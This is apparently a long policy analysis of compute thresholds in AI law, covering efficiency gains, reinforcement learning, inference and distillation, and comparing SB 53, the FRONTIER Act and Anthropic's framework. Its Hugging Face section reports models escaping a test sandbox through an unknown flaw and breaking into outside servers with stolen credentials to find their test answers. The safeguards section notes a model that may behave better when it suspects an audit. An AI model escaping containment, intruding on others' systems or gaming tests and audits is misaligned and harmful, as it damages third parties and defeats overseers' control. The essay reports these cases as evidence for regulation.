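The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's, so the factor of 352 depends on extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. A modest error in the curve's exponent would change the factor considerably. The American threshold is nearly 8,000 times higher than even the end point of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Its evidence that some gains depend on scale is much stronger than its estimate of how large those gains become.

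It also casts doubt on using the long historical record to forecast how a legal threshold will age. Both of the large gains had already happened when the White House and the EU chose their figures in late 2023, so only later improvements can make those figures out of date. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the starting point matters with a hypothetical series of ever larger models that use the mixture-of-experts design. The efficiency of these models grows by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers. A threshold should be judged against the methods in use when lawmakers chose it.

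Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to show how an AI company probably measures its own progress. The company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 to match the new model, and concludes that efficiency has improved by a factor of 3.3. But part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. If the company used its new methods to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, which would be a gain of only 2.5.

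A regulator with a fixed threshold needs another number, the least compute with which 2026 methods can match the 2025 model, because the capability it worries about stays the same. If the gain in Davidson's example keeps shrinking with scale at the same pace, the gain for this comparison is about 2.1, and the compute needed falls from 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^24. If a company reported a factor of 3.3, the regulator would expect 3 × 10^24.

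Davidson asks whether AI could improve itself explosively without more computing power, and concludes that the dependence of efficiency gains on scale is probably only a small obstacle. He guesses that companies compare their methods every few months, which leaves little time for growth in compute to distort the result. The distortion may be larger for a threshold that stays in force for years. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of about 4.1 times a year in the compute budgets for training notable models, or nearly 70 times over three years. At that rate, companies will by then be developing methods at a scale far above the one the regulator had in mind, and some of those methods will do little for a smaller run.

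The formula with g = 6 therefore probably overstates how quickly an old capability comes within reach of small training runs. But even if the rate for a fixed capability were only 2.1, the same as Gundlach and colleagues' historical figure, a capability that in October 2023 needed 10^26 operations, the American threshold, would have needed about 10^25 in December 2026. A small developer may also be able to train on a stronger model's outputs instead of relying on better algorithms alone. These estimates exclude that help, because Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data.

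### Wider access and stronger leaders

Better efficiency lets more developers reach a capability that used to be expensive, and lets the richest developers go further with the compute they already have. Pilz, Heim and Brown call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Their model combines algorithmic efficiency with the falling price of chips, since both determine what a developer can train for a given sum.

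Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and g is three. The developer is over California's threshold, so it must report serious incidents to the state. Within eight months, another company can reach the same capability with 10^26 operations. After two years it needs only 2.2 × 10^25, which costs about $31 million at the earlier price, or about $16 million if chips have improved at the pace Heim and Koessler cite. The second company has no duties under SB 53, although its model could do the same damage, so a fixed threshold handles this access effect badly.

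Two years on, the first developer can use another 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that would originally have taken 1.8 × 10^27. This is the performance effect. The new model remains above the threshold, so the law still covers the company with the most capable model. If lawmakers mainly want to monitor the most capable models, efficiency growth weakens their threshold less than the formula suggests.

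The two effects also make the first filter somewhat useful as an early warning. The largest developers tend to reach new capabilities first, and Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that governments should use the interval before those capabilities spread. On the figures above, a capability that first appears at 10^26 becomes available at 10^25 between 1.3 and 2.1 years later. By testing the first model, a government could learn what to expect and have time to prepare defences or rules that apply to smaller models.

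If efficiency gains depend on scale, the largest developers benefit more from each new method than smaller rivals do. That strengthens the performance effect and slows the access effect, which gives governments more time. Gundlach and colleagues add that some improvements may be hard to recognise in small experiments, and might even make a small model worse. Any treaty ceiling on the size of training runs could therefore slow the discovery of better methods as well as their use.

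But the performance effect keeps leading companies above a fixed threshold only if they keep using as much training compute as before. A company can instead use better methods to make an equally impressive advance with a smaller training run. It may prefer this because a smaller model is cheaper to serve and leaves more chips free for experiments. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP indicates that this has happened at one leading company. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some frontier models as well as those that follow a year or two later.

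### Faster progress at Anthropic

Whether g is still rising now depends partly on AI systems, which do a growing share of the research at leading companies. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

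Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a METR estimate reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

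The baseline period began just before April 2024, when, according to Epoch AI, the whole industry sped up. If both findings are right, Anthropic has sped up again from a pace that was already fast by earlier standards.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration in AI progress, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

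In Ho and colleagues' model, capability gained at constant compute is proportional to the logarithm of g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. If a developer's methods add capability twice as fast, g is therefore squared, so a factor of 3 a year becomes 9 and a factor of 6 becomes 36. The time for a tenfold fall in compute halves, from 2.1 years to just over one, or from 1.3 years to less than eight months. If the methods add capability only 1.4 times as fast, which is METR's lower figure, the time would drop to about 18 months or 11 months.

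These values are illustrations, because METR did not publish a value of g. It measured total progress on tests, and that progress also depends on how much compute Anthropic used. If growth in compute contributed as much as before, better methods must have sped up by more than the total did. But the tests cover tasks with clear right answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. Many of the tests are also close to their maximum scores, which makes recent differences harder to measure.

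One company's rate of efficiency improvement would not apply to every company. Anthropic can use its own methods immediately, while a competitor has to rediscover them, hire someone who knows them or wait for them to leak. The compute needed for a given capability may therefore fall faster at Anthropic than elsewhere. Until competitors catch up, a single legal figure will be further out of date for Anthropic than for them.

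A regulator deciding how often to change a threshold would want to know these rates, but the public has little access to them. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress among the redacted material. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since spreading efficient methods would lower the compute that other companies need. But the redactions leave lawmakers to estimate g from public test scores and outsiders' guesses about training compute.

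## What does training compute fail to measure?

Among general language models released at about the same time, those trained with more compute are usually, but not always, more capable. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, acknowledged that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones but argued that the models at the frontier had consistently been those with the most training compute. The link is close enough that when Epoch estimated training compute from test scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average and rarely by more than 5. Of two such models, one trained with a hundred times more compute is almost certainly more capable, while a twofold difference is only weak evidence of which is better.

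Some of this scatter reflects developers' skill. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that a company whose methods are a year behind needs about six times as much compute to match a competitor's model.

Larger errors come from sources of ability that a count of training operations leaves out. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI developer Cohere, described many of them in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She concluded that thresholds as governments had written them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The essay appeared in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, so later models are a fair test of its claims.

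### Better data

The formula 6 × N × D counts tokens without regard to what they contain. A page of spam takes as many operations as a page of a textbook. Developers who remove duplicates and low-quality documents can often train an equally good model on fewer tokens. If they can do it with half the tokens, they halve the training compute.

Training compute does not measure the quality of the training data. According to court documents cited in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), Meta's Llama 3 team decided to train on LibGen, a pirate library of books, because they could not reach GPT-4's level without it. The indexed web still held about 30 times as many unused tokens as a GPT-4-level run needs, but Meta was short of good text, and using more compute to train on ordinary web pages would not have helped as much.

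Hooker gives examples of small models that beat much bigger ones. Llama 3 8B, for instance, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters. But training compute also depends on the amount of training data. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, so they took roughly 3.8 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP respectively. Ranking the two by compute still puts the weaker model first, but the gap is about fivefold rather than 22-fold, and the Llama model is also seven months newer.

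### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training software makes the successful steps more likely. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six more. Consider again the hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. If it makes 64 attempts at each of a million problems, at 10,000 tokens an attempt, the cost is

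8 × (5 × 10^10) × (6.4 × 10^11) ≈ 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about 5 percent of the pre-training compute. A regulator would hardly notice the addition, but the model might be far better at mathematics and programming.

The best public evidence of how much this stage can add comes from the two leading American companies. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models, and Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's. Kaplan set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale using Ho and colleagues' method. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on an Anthropic model card, the internal version covers about 300 models and relies mostly on Anthropic's own tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. 机器之心 reports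 these values from Kaplan's charts:

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |

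Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a loss of 0.9 at OpenAI cannot be compared with 0.28 at Anthropic. Within each company, however, models with similar losses have different scores. Three OpenAI models with nearly the same loss are 22 points apart, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnets are about 10 points apart with no visible change in loss.

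OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and o3 within two months of each other, yet ranking them by loss puts them in the wrong order. Anthropic's August model and Opus 5.5 are also in the wrong order, although their gap of less than two points may be noise. The index has no natural unit, so the order of GPT-4.5 and o3 means more than the exact size of the gap between them.

Kaplan, quoted in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), says that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model that predicts text well will be at least fairly capable, and reinforcement learning may make it considerably more capable.

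The timing of progress at OpenAI and Anthropic fits this account. In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The writer suggests that each company sped up when it scaled up reinforcement learning. METR instead attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance with research, and public data cannot settle which explanation is right.

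### What the loss figures leave open about total compute

The figures are evidence against any measure that developers take before reinforcement learning begins, such as a limit on pre-training loss or a count of pre-training compute alone. In 2024, when post-training was usually a small addition, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, but that advice looks worse now.

But the EU and California count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, and Kaplan's comparison does not show that total compute would have ranked GPT-4.5 and o3 wrongly. Total compute ranks them correctly only if o3's total, including reinforcement learning, was higher than GPT-4.5's. OpenAI has not published either total, though Epoch's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

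Loss also differs from pre-training compute, because a developer with better data or methods reaches a lower loss with the same number of operations. Kaplan thinks total training compute now reflects capability much less well than loss does, because algorithms have improved so fast. That would weaken the case for compute thresholds, given how loss ranks GPT-4.5 and o3. Outsiders can't check Kaplan's claim without the compute totals of individual models, which Anthropic has not published.

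The link between loss and ability has also changed over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 OpenAI models, found that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. According to 机器之心, METR saw no comparable acceleration in the capability index.

### Inference compute

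o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer, and that takes operations no training threshold counts. When OpenAI announced o1, it showed the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics test rising with the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and rising again with the compute spent on each question. Some of the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 therefore probably belong to inference.

Ord, a researcher at Oxford, has worked out what this means for governance. Earlier studies found that ten times as much inference often improves performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. From these Ord takes a rule of thumb, in powers of ten:

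effective exponent = training exponent + 0.7 × inference exponent.

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference then has an effective training compute of 10^26.8 FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which Ord rounds to 10^27. The studies' range would put the figure between 10^26 and 10^28, so even the low end raises the model from well below the European threshold to the American one.

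Multiplying inference compute by 10,000 is prohibitively expensive for a company with millions of users, but it can be cheap for a single question. If the model has 50 billion active parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 10^14 operations, and 10,000 times that is 10^18. An H100 at the speed used earlier would need about 40 minutes, which costs roughly $1.40. Chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text, so the true cost may be several times higher, but somebody with a few hard problems could still easily pay it.

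The main obstacle, as Ord acknowledges, is that many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of inference. Companies have been raising that limit. OpenAI showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps with some tasks much more than others, especially those whose answers can be checked and those that take people a long time. Breaking into a computer system is one such task, because an attacker can test whether an attempt works.

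Using heavy compute at inference limits how widely a developer can deploy the resulting capability. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. The danger therefore comes more from a few people getting very strong answers than from everyone getting them.

Ord objects that adding inference to the total would make the law regulate dangerous uses rather than dangerous objects. The law would cover a downloaded model when one user ran it but not when another did. Ord also considers a lower training threshold, such as 10^24, for models post-trained to reason at length, but thinks it would make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls for separate rules for inference, with training thresholds kept as a pre-screen.

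When Ord wrote, unnamed employees at the leading companies were reporting only modest gains from larger pre-training runs. OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 suggest that progress in pre-training has since picked up, which weakens Ord's forecast that the era of pre-training was ending. But the argument about thresholds depends only on inference adding ability.

### Distillation

A developer can train a small "student" model to imitate worked solutions from a stronger "teacher" model, which avoids most of the search that the teacher's training required. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek fine-tuned several small Qwen and Llama models on text generated by R1, which gave them much of R1's skill at mathematics.

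Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens to train a student model with 8 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student on them takes 4.8 × 10^22. The European rules count both toward the student's total but leave out the teacher's own training, even if that took 10^26 FLOP. The student's total is therefore about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold. The Commission could still classify the student by its benchmark results, as Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes.

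A distilled model rarely surpasses the larger model it learned from, so a dangerous ability that spreads by distillation has usually already appeared in the larger model, where a regulator had a chance to see it. Ord describes a process that may be an exception. A developer lets a model reason for longer than usual, trains a new version to give the improved answers directly, and repeats the cycle. DeepMind built its Go program AlphaGo Zero this way, without a larger model to learn from. The program played 25,000 games against itself while searching thousands of positions ahead, then learned to predict the moves the search had chosen. With language models, each cycle might add more ability than the number of computing operations it uses would suggest.

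### Specialised models

A model of proteins or DNA doesn't have to learn grammar, history or programming, so it can be among the best in its field after a comparatively small training run. Hooker gives the example of xTrimoPGLM, a protein model trained with about six times the 10^23 operations that Biden's order set as the threshold for biological models. Its training compute was still only around 6 percent of the general European threshold and 0.6 percent of the general American one. Many other biological models were within a factor of ten of the 10^23 threshold.

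These models seemed no riskier to Hooker than earlier ones, which suggested that the 10^23 threshold was too low for its purpose. It was also easy to avoid, because it applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could keep such data just under half of the total and face the 10^26 threshold instead. Hooker names two models, Galactica-120B and Llama-molinst-protein-7b, that could work with biological sequences despite being trained mainly on other data. This evidence dates from 2024 and concerns an order no longer in force. Neither SB 53 nor the EU's systemic-risk tier covers a model that works only with proteins or DNA.

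A model can also be less capable than its training compute suggests. A model that serves many languages needs extra compute for each one, so it may reach a threshold while it is still weaker in every language than an English-only model is in English.

### Safeguards and behaviour

A model's danger depends partly on how it tends to behave. Hooker points out that compute thresholds put two models trained with equal compute in the same category even if only one has had safety training.

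Anthropic's data compare four models that went through post-training in the same period. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. If their training compute rose in the same order, it would roughly track their abilities, but the models with more compute would be the ones that behaved better in the audit. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it suspected an audit.

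### Is a rough filter good enough?

Later models have confirmed Hooker's central point that methods outside pre-training would change what a given amount of compute can do. Hooker's essay cited gains equivalent to between 5 and 20 times the compute, much smaller than the 600-fold gain in Ord's example. Anthropic's disclosure that some frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train supports Hooker's claim that smaller training runs could produce leading models.

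Some of Hooker's other criticisms are now weaker. Hooker worried that thresholds would be merely "decorative" because they covered almost no models in use, but by mid-2025 Epoch listed 33 models above the European threshold. Hooker also complained that no law explained how to count operations, but much of that is now covered in the Commission's guidelines.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these gaps but deny that they matter so much. Heim and Koessler call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided", because they see capability tests as a supplement to compute thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes compute as a simple but imprecise way to pre-select models that deserve attention. On this view, the first filter only has to be roughly right, because capability tests follow.

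A safety margin deals well with the ordinary scatter among general models. Most of that scatter is within a factor of five, so a lawmaker could set the threshold ten times lower than seems necessary and miss very little. The margin works poorly for heavy inference, distillation and specialised models, because training compute understates their capabilities and can do so by a factor of hundreds. A 600-fold gain like the one in Ord's example would lift a model trained with about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to the level of one trained with 10^26. A legislature that relied on a safety margin alone would therefore have to lower its threshold to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. A training run of that size costs about $220,000 at the price given earlier, so the threshold would cover the university laboratories it was supposed to leave alone.

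## Should the figure be lowered, raised or joined to another test?

A compute threshold that is too high leaves dangerous models unexamined, while one that is too low makes developers of harmless models spend time and money on duties that protect no one. Moving the figure reduces one error but increases the other, so the right level depends on how serious each error is.

People who disagree about where to set the threshold may really disagree about the duties it should trigger, as a rough calculation shows. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that about 53 models released by the end of 2026 will fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. If the duties cost $1 million per model, an invented figure, lowering the American threshold to the European one would cost developers about $53 million. California's SB 53 counts damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, so the change would pay for itself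 if it had about a 5 percent chance of preventing one such incident. But if the duties delayed each release by months and cost $100 million per model, the total would be $5.3 billion and the case for lowering the threshold would be much weaker.

The dispute in the United States intensified in 2026. Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations, a bipartisan House bill kept 10^26, and a series of security incidents put pressure on California to extend its law.

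### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. It ran them in a sandbox, a closed environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and got in using stolen credentials and other methods. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging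 Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. That could be an argument for lowering the law's 10^26 threshold if the models involved took less than 10^26 operations to train, because they would then not be frontier models under the law. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI does not publish their training compute.

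But OpenAI would have had no clear duty to report even if both models had been far above the threshold, mainly because nobody was hurt. Under *California SB 53* (2025), losing control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. KQED adds that the law excludes safety evaluations of this kind, but the exclusion seems narrower than KQED suggests. It belongs to a clause about models that deceive their developer and covers tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

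The two main federal proposals differ on this point. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June has the lower compute threshold but keeps the injury requirement for loss of control, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report the incident under it either. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, has the higher threshold but treats any loss of control of a frontier model as reportable. It would have required a report if either model was above 10^26. For this incident, the definition of a reportable event mattered at least as much as the compute figure.

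Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, drew a similar lesson from the incident and sought to add language to the bill on how companies contain their models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Governor Newsom of California convened a group of experts, and the state published the group's recommendations in November as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), they include broader incident reporting, which bears directly on the Hugging Face case. They would also set baseline standards for "all AI companies", require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous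 OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Newsom presented the recommendations as a blueprint for legislation, so they are not yet binding.

Standards for all AI companies would need no compute threshold, but they would also cover firms that pose almost no risk, so legislators would have to keep them light. A compute threshold helps a regulator decide which models to examine before anyone knows which are dangerous. It is of little use for the shutdown power, because by the time a state orders a shutdown, it already has evidence about the particular model.

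### Lowering the figure to 10^25

Anthropic's framework would cover developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to publish a safety framework and a risk report every six months, and engage an independent evaluator. A government agency would review these compute and financial thresholds at least once a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the combined test covers only a few companies.

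The framework gives little reasoning for 10^25 FLOP beyond Anthropic's "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". A better reason is Kaplan's statement in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A law that covered only models above 10^26 could miss some of the most capable models on sale, including Anthropic's own. Anthropic's proposal would cover more of its own products than California's definition does, which makes it somewhat more credible than if the added burden fell only on its rivals.

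In an October post, the venture capitalist David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of the post). Sacks allowed that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

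Sacks is right that a typical model at 10^25 is no longer at the frontier. Grok-3, released in early 2025, took about 46 times as much compute by Epoch's estimate, and Mistral and Huawei had both passed 10^25 with models that few people would rank among the world's best. But this does not show that 10^26 is the better figure, because frontier and ordinary models now overlap between 10^25 and 10^26. Any threshold in that range will either include some ordinary models or leave out some very capable ones.

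The claim about start-ups does not hold for the June framework. A young company can train a model at 10^25 operations for about $14 million at the chip price used earlier. The framework would not cover that company until it earned $500 million a year from AI or spent $1 billion a year on AI research, and by then few people would call it a start-up in need of protection.

Sacks's argument is stronger as a claim about what will "eventually" happen. If the computation a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the cost of a run of 10^25 operations will fall below $1 million in about eight years. Nearly any company that trains its own large model will then meet the compute condition, and the size test alone will determine which of them are covered. Anthropic would adjust the $500 million for inflation, but not for the growth of the AI industry. As software companies build AI into more of their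 products, more of their ordinary revenue may count as "AI-derived". The rules could then cover many large, established companies, but still not small ones.

The framework also leaves unclear whether a large software company "develops" a model above 10^25 when it fine-tunes a model that somebody else trained. The European Commission's guidelines settle this with the one-third rule. An American law with a 10^25 threshold would need a similar rule, because the threshold covers several models that anyone can download and modify.

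### A federal figure that can only rise

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill's definition of a frontier model closely follows the one in SB 53, with the same figure of 10^26 and the same rule that later training counts towards it.

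The bill then sorts developers into three tiers, and those in a higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The money tests cover the developer and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Company test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
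| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; have an independent audit every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed outside body for continuing assessment of its safeguards |

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years, but could only increase them. The official would have to choose the level that best covers models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in algorithmic efficiency. Those gains are often a reason to lower the figure, but only Congress could do that, by amending the law.

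Allowing the threshold only to rise protects companies from a regulator that wants to extend its reach. This would make sense if 10^26 were already low enough to include every model of concern and would cover too many models as training runs grew. Anthropic's disclosure has made that view harder to defend than it was in 2024, when it was a natural one to hold.

The figure also has greater consequences here than in SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a provisional finding and 90 days on a final one. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would not be a frontier model, so the Secretary could not use this power against it, however strong the evidence of danger. It would be simple to keep the threshold for routine reports and drop it for emergencies.

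States might not be able to fill the gap. Trahan's office says the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, independent auditing or incident reporting, and is aimed at laws such as SB 53. If California later lowered its threshold to 10^25, the federal law would probably override the change. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes.

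OpenAI's federal proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, leaves the question mostly open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the proposal specifies how it would override state law far more fully than how to define or measure thresholds. The effect of overriding state law depends heavily on those missing definitions, since a high federal threshold could leave many models under no comparable rule.

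### Joining compute to the size of the company

Most American proposals pair a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. This moves partway toward what policy researchers call entity-based regulation, in which rules apply to a company and its practices rather than to each model separately. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists deciding which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years.

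The effect of a second test depends on whether it is joined to the compute test with "and" or "or". If a developer must exceed both a compute figure and a revenue figure, the revenue test can only remove developers from the law. It spares small companies, but it cannot catch a dangerous model that the compute test missed. If exceeding either figure is enough, the revenue test adds developers and catches some of those models, but it also covers more harmless ones. Anthropic's proposal lowers the compute figure to miss fewer dangerous models, then adds a size test with "and" to limit the extra burden.

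The effect is easiest to see with four hypothetical developers. The table assumes that each offers its model in all the places concerned.

| Developer | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework | EU systemic-risk tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory; largest model 8 × 10^25; $5 billion a year from AI | Outside | Outside | Covered | Covered |
| New laboratory; model of 3 × 10^26; no revenue; $2 billion a year on AI research | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Covered | Covered |
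| Start-up; model of 1.2 × 10^25; $20 million in revenue; $60 million a year on AI research | Outside | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| Established company; distilled models up to 4.5 × 10^23; $2 billion a year from AI | Outside | Outside | Outside | Only if the Commission designates a model |

The second row shows a weakness in the FRONTIER Act. Its higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent billions before selling anything would not have to write a safety framework. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes an earlier draft, from June, that set its tiers by revenue alone, at $50 million and $500 million a year. That draft would have left out the same laboratory entirely. Anthropic's "revenue or research spending" test is better here because a laboratory can meet it through research spending alone.

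None of the American proposals would cover the company in the last row, whose models are small but may be very capable. To cover it, a law would have to drop compute as a condition and apply to any AI developer above a certain size. Such a law would also cover a laboratory that keeps every training run under 10^26, including its internal research and all its models. Like a compute threshold, it would still miss a small firm with a dangerous specialised model.

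Revenue has a large advantage over compute because companies already report it to tax authorities and usually to auditors. AI revenue is harder to measure. Google, for instance, uses AI in its search engine, and someone would have to decide how much of its advertising income to count. SB 53 avoids this problem by using total revenue, but a retailer with a large research group then meets the revenue test as easily as an AI company.

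Research spending is closer to what regulators care about but harder to define. The FRONTIER Act counts money spent on security and evaluation as well as on training, fine-tuning and modifying models. A company spending just under $1 billion could therefore move into a higher tier by spending more on safety testing. The amounts are probably too small to change many decisions, but lawmakers could easily exclude them.

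A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, goes further in this direction. Alongside training compute above 10^26, it lists a company's valuation, capital raised, research spending, revenue and number of AI staff, and it has a separate requirement about capability. The long list makes it harder for regulators to miss a major developer. It also gives companies and regulators many more figures to dispute, and some of them, such as a private company's valuation, can change by billions of dollars in a single funding round.

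### Testing what models can do

A capability threshold would directly cover models that gain their abilities through distillation, long reasoning or specialised data. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen should exceed the threshold whether its training took 10^23 or 10^27 operations. The threshold would not need to change as algorithms improved. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall and that a capability threshold may then make sense, but it does not propose one yet.

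Its framework already uses capability at a later stage. A covered developer would have to publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and tests, when it released a model materially more capable than its earlier ones in any of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. A developer could train a larger model without publishing a new card if the model was no more capable in these areas and had equally strong safeguards.

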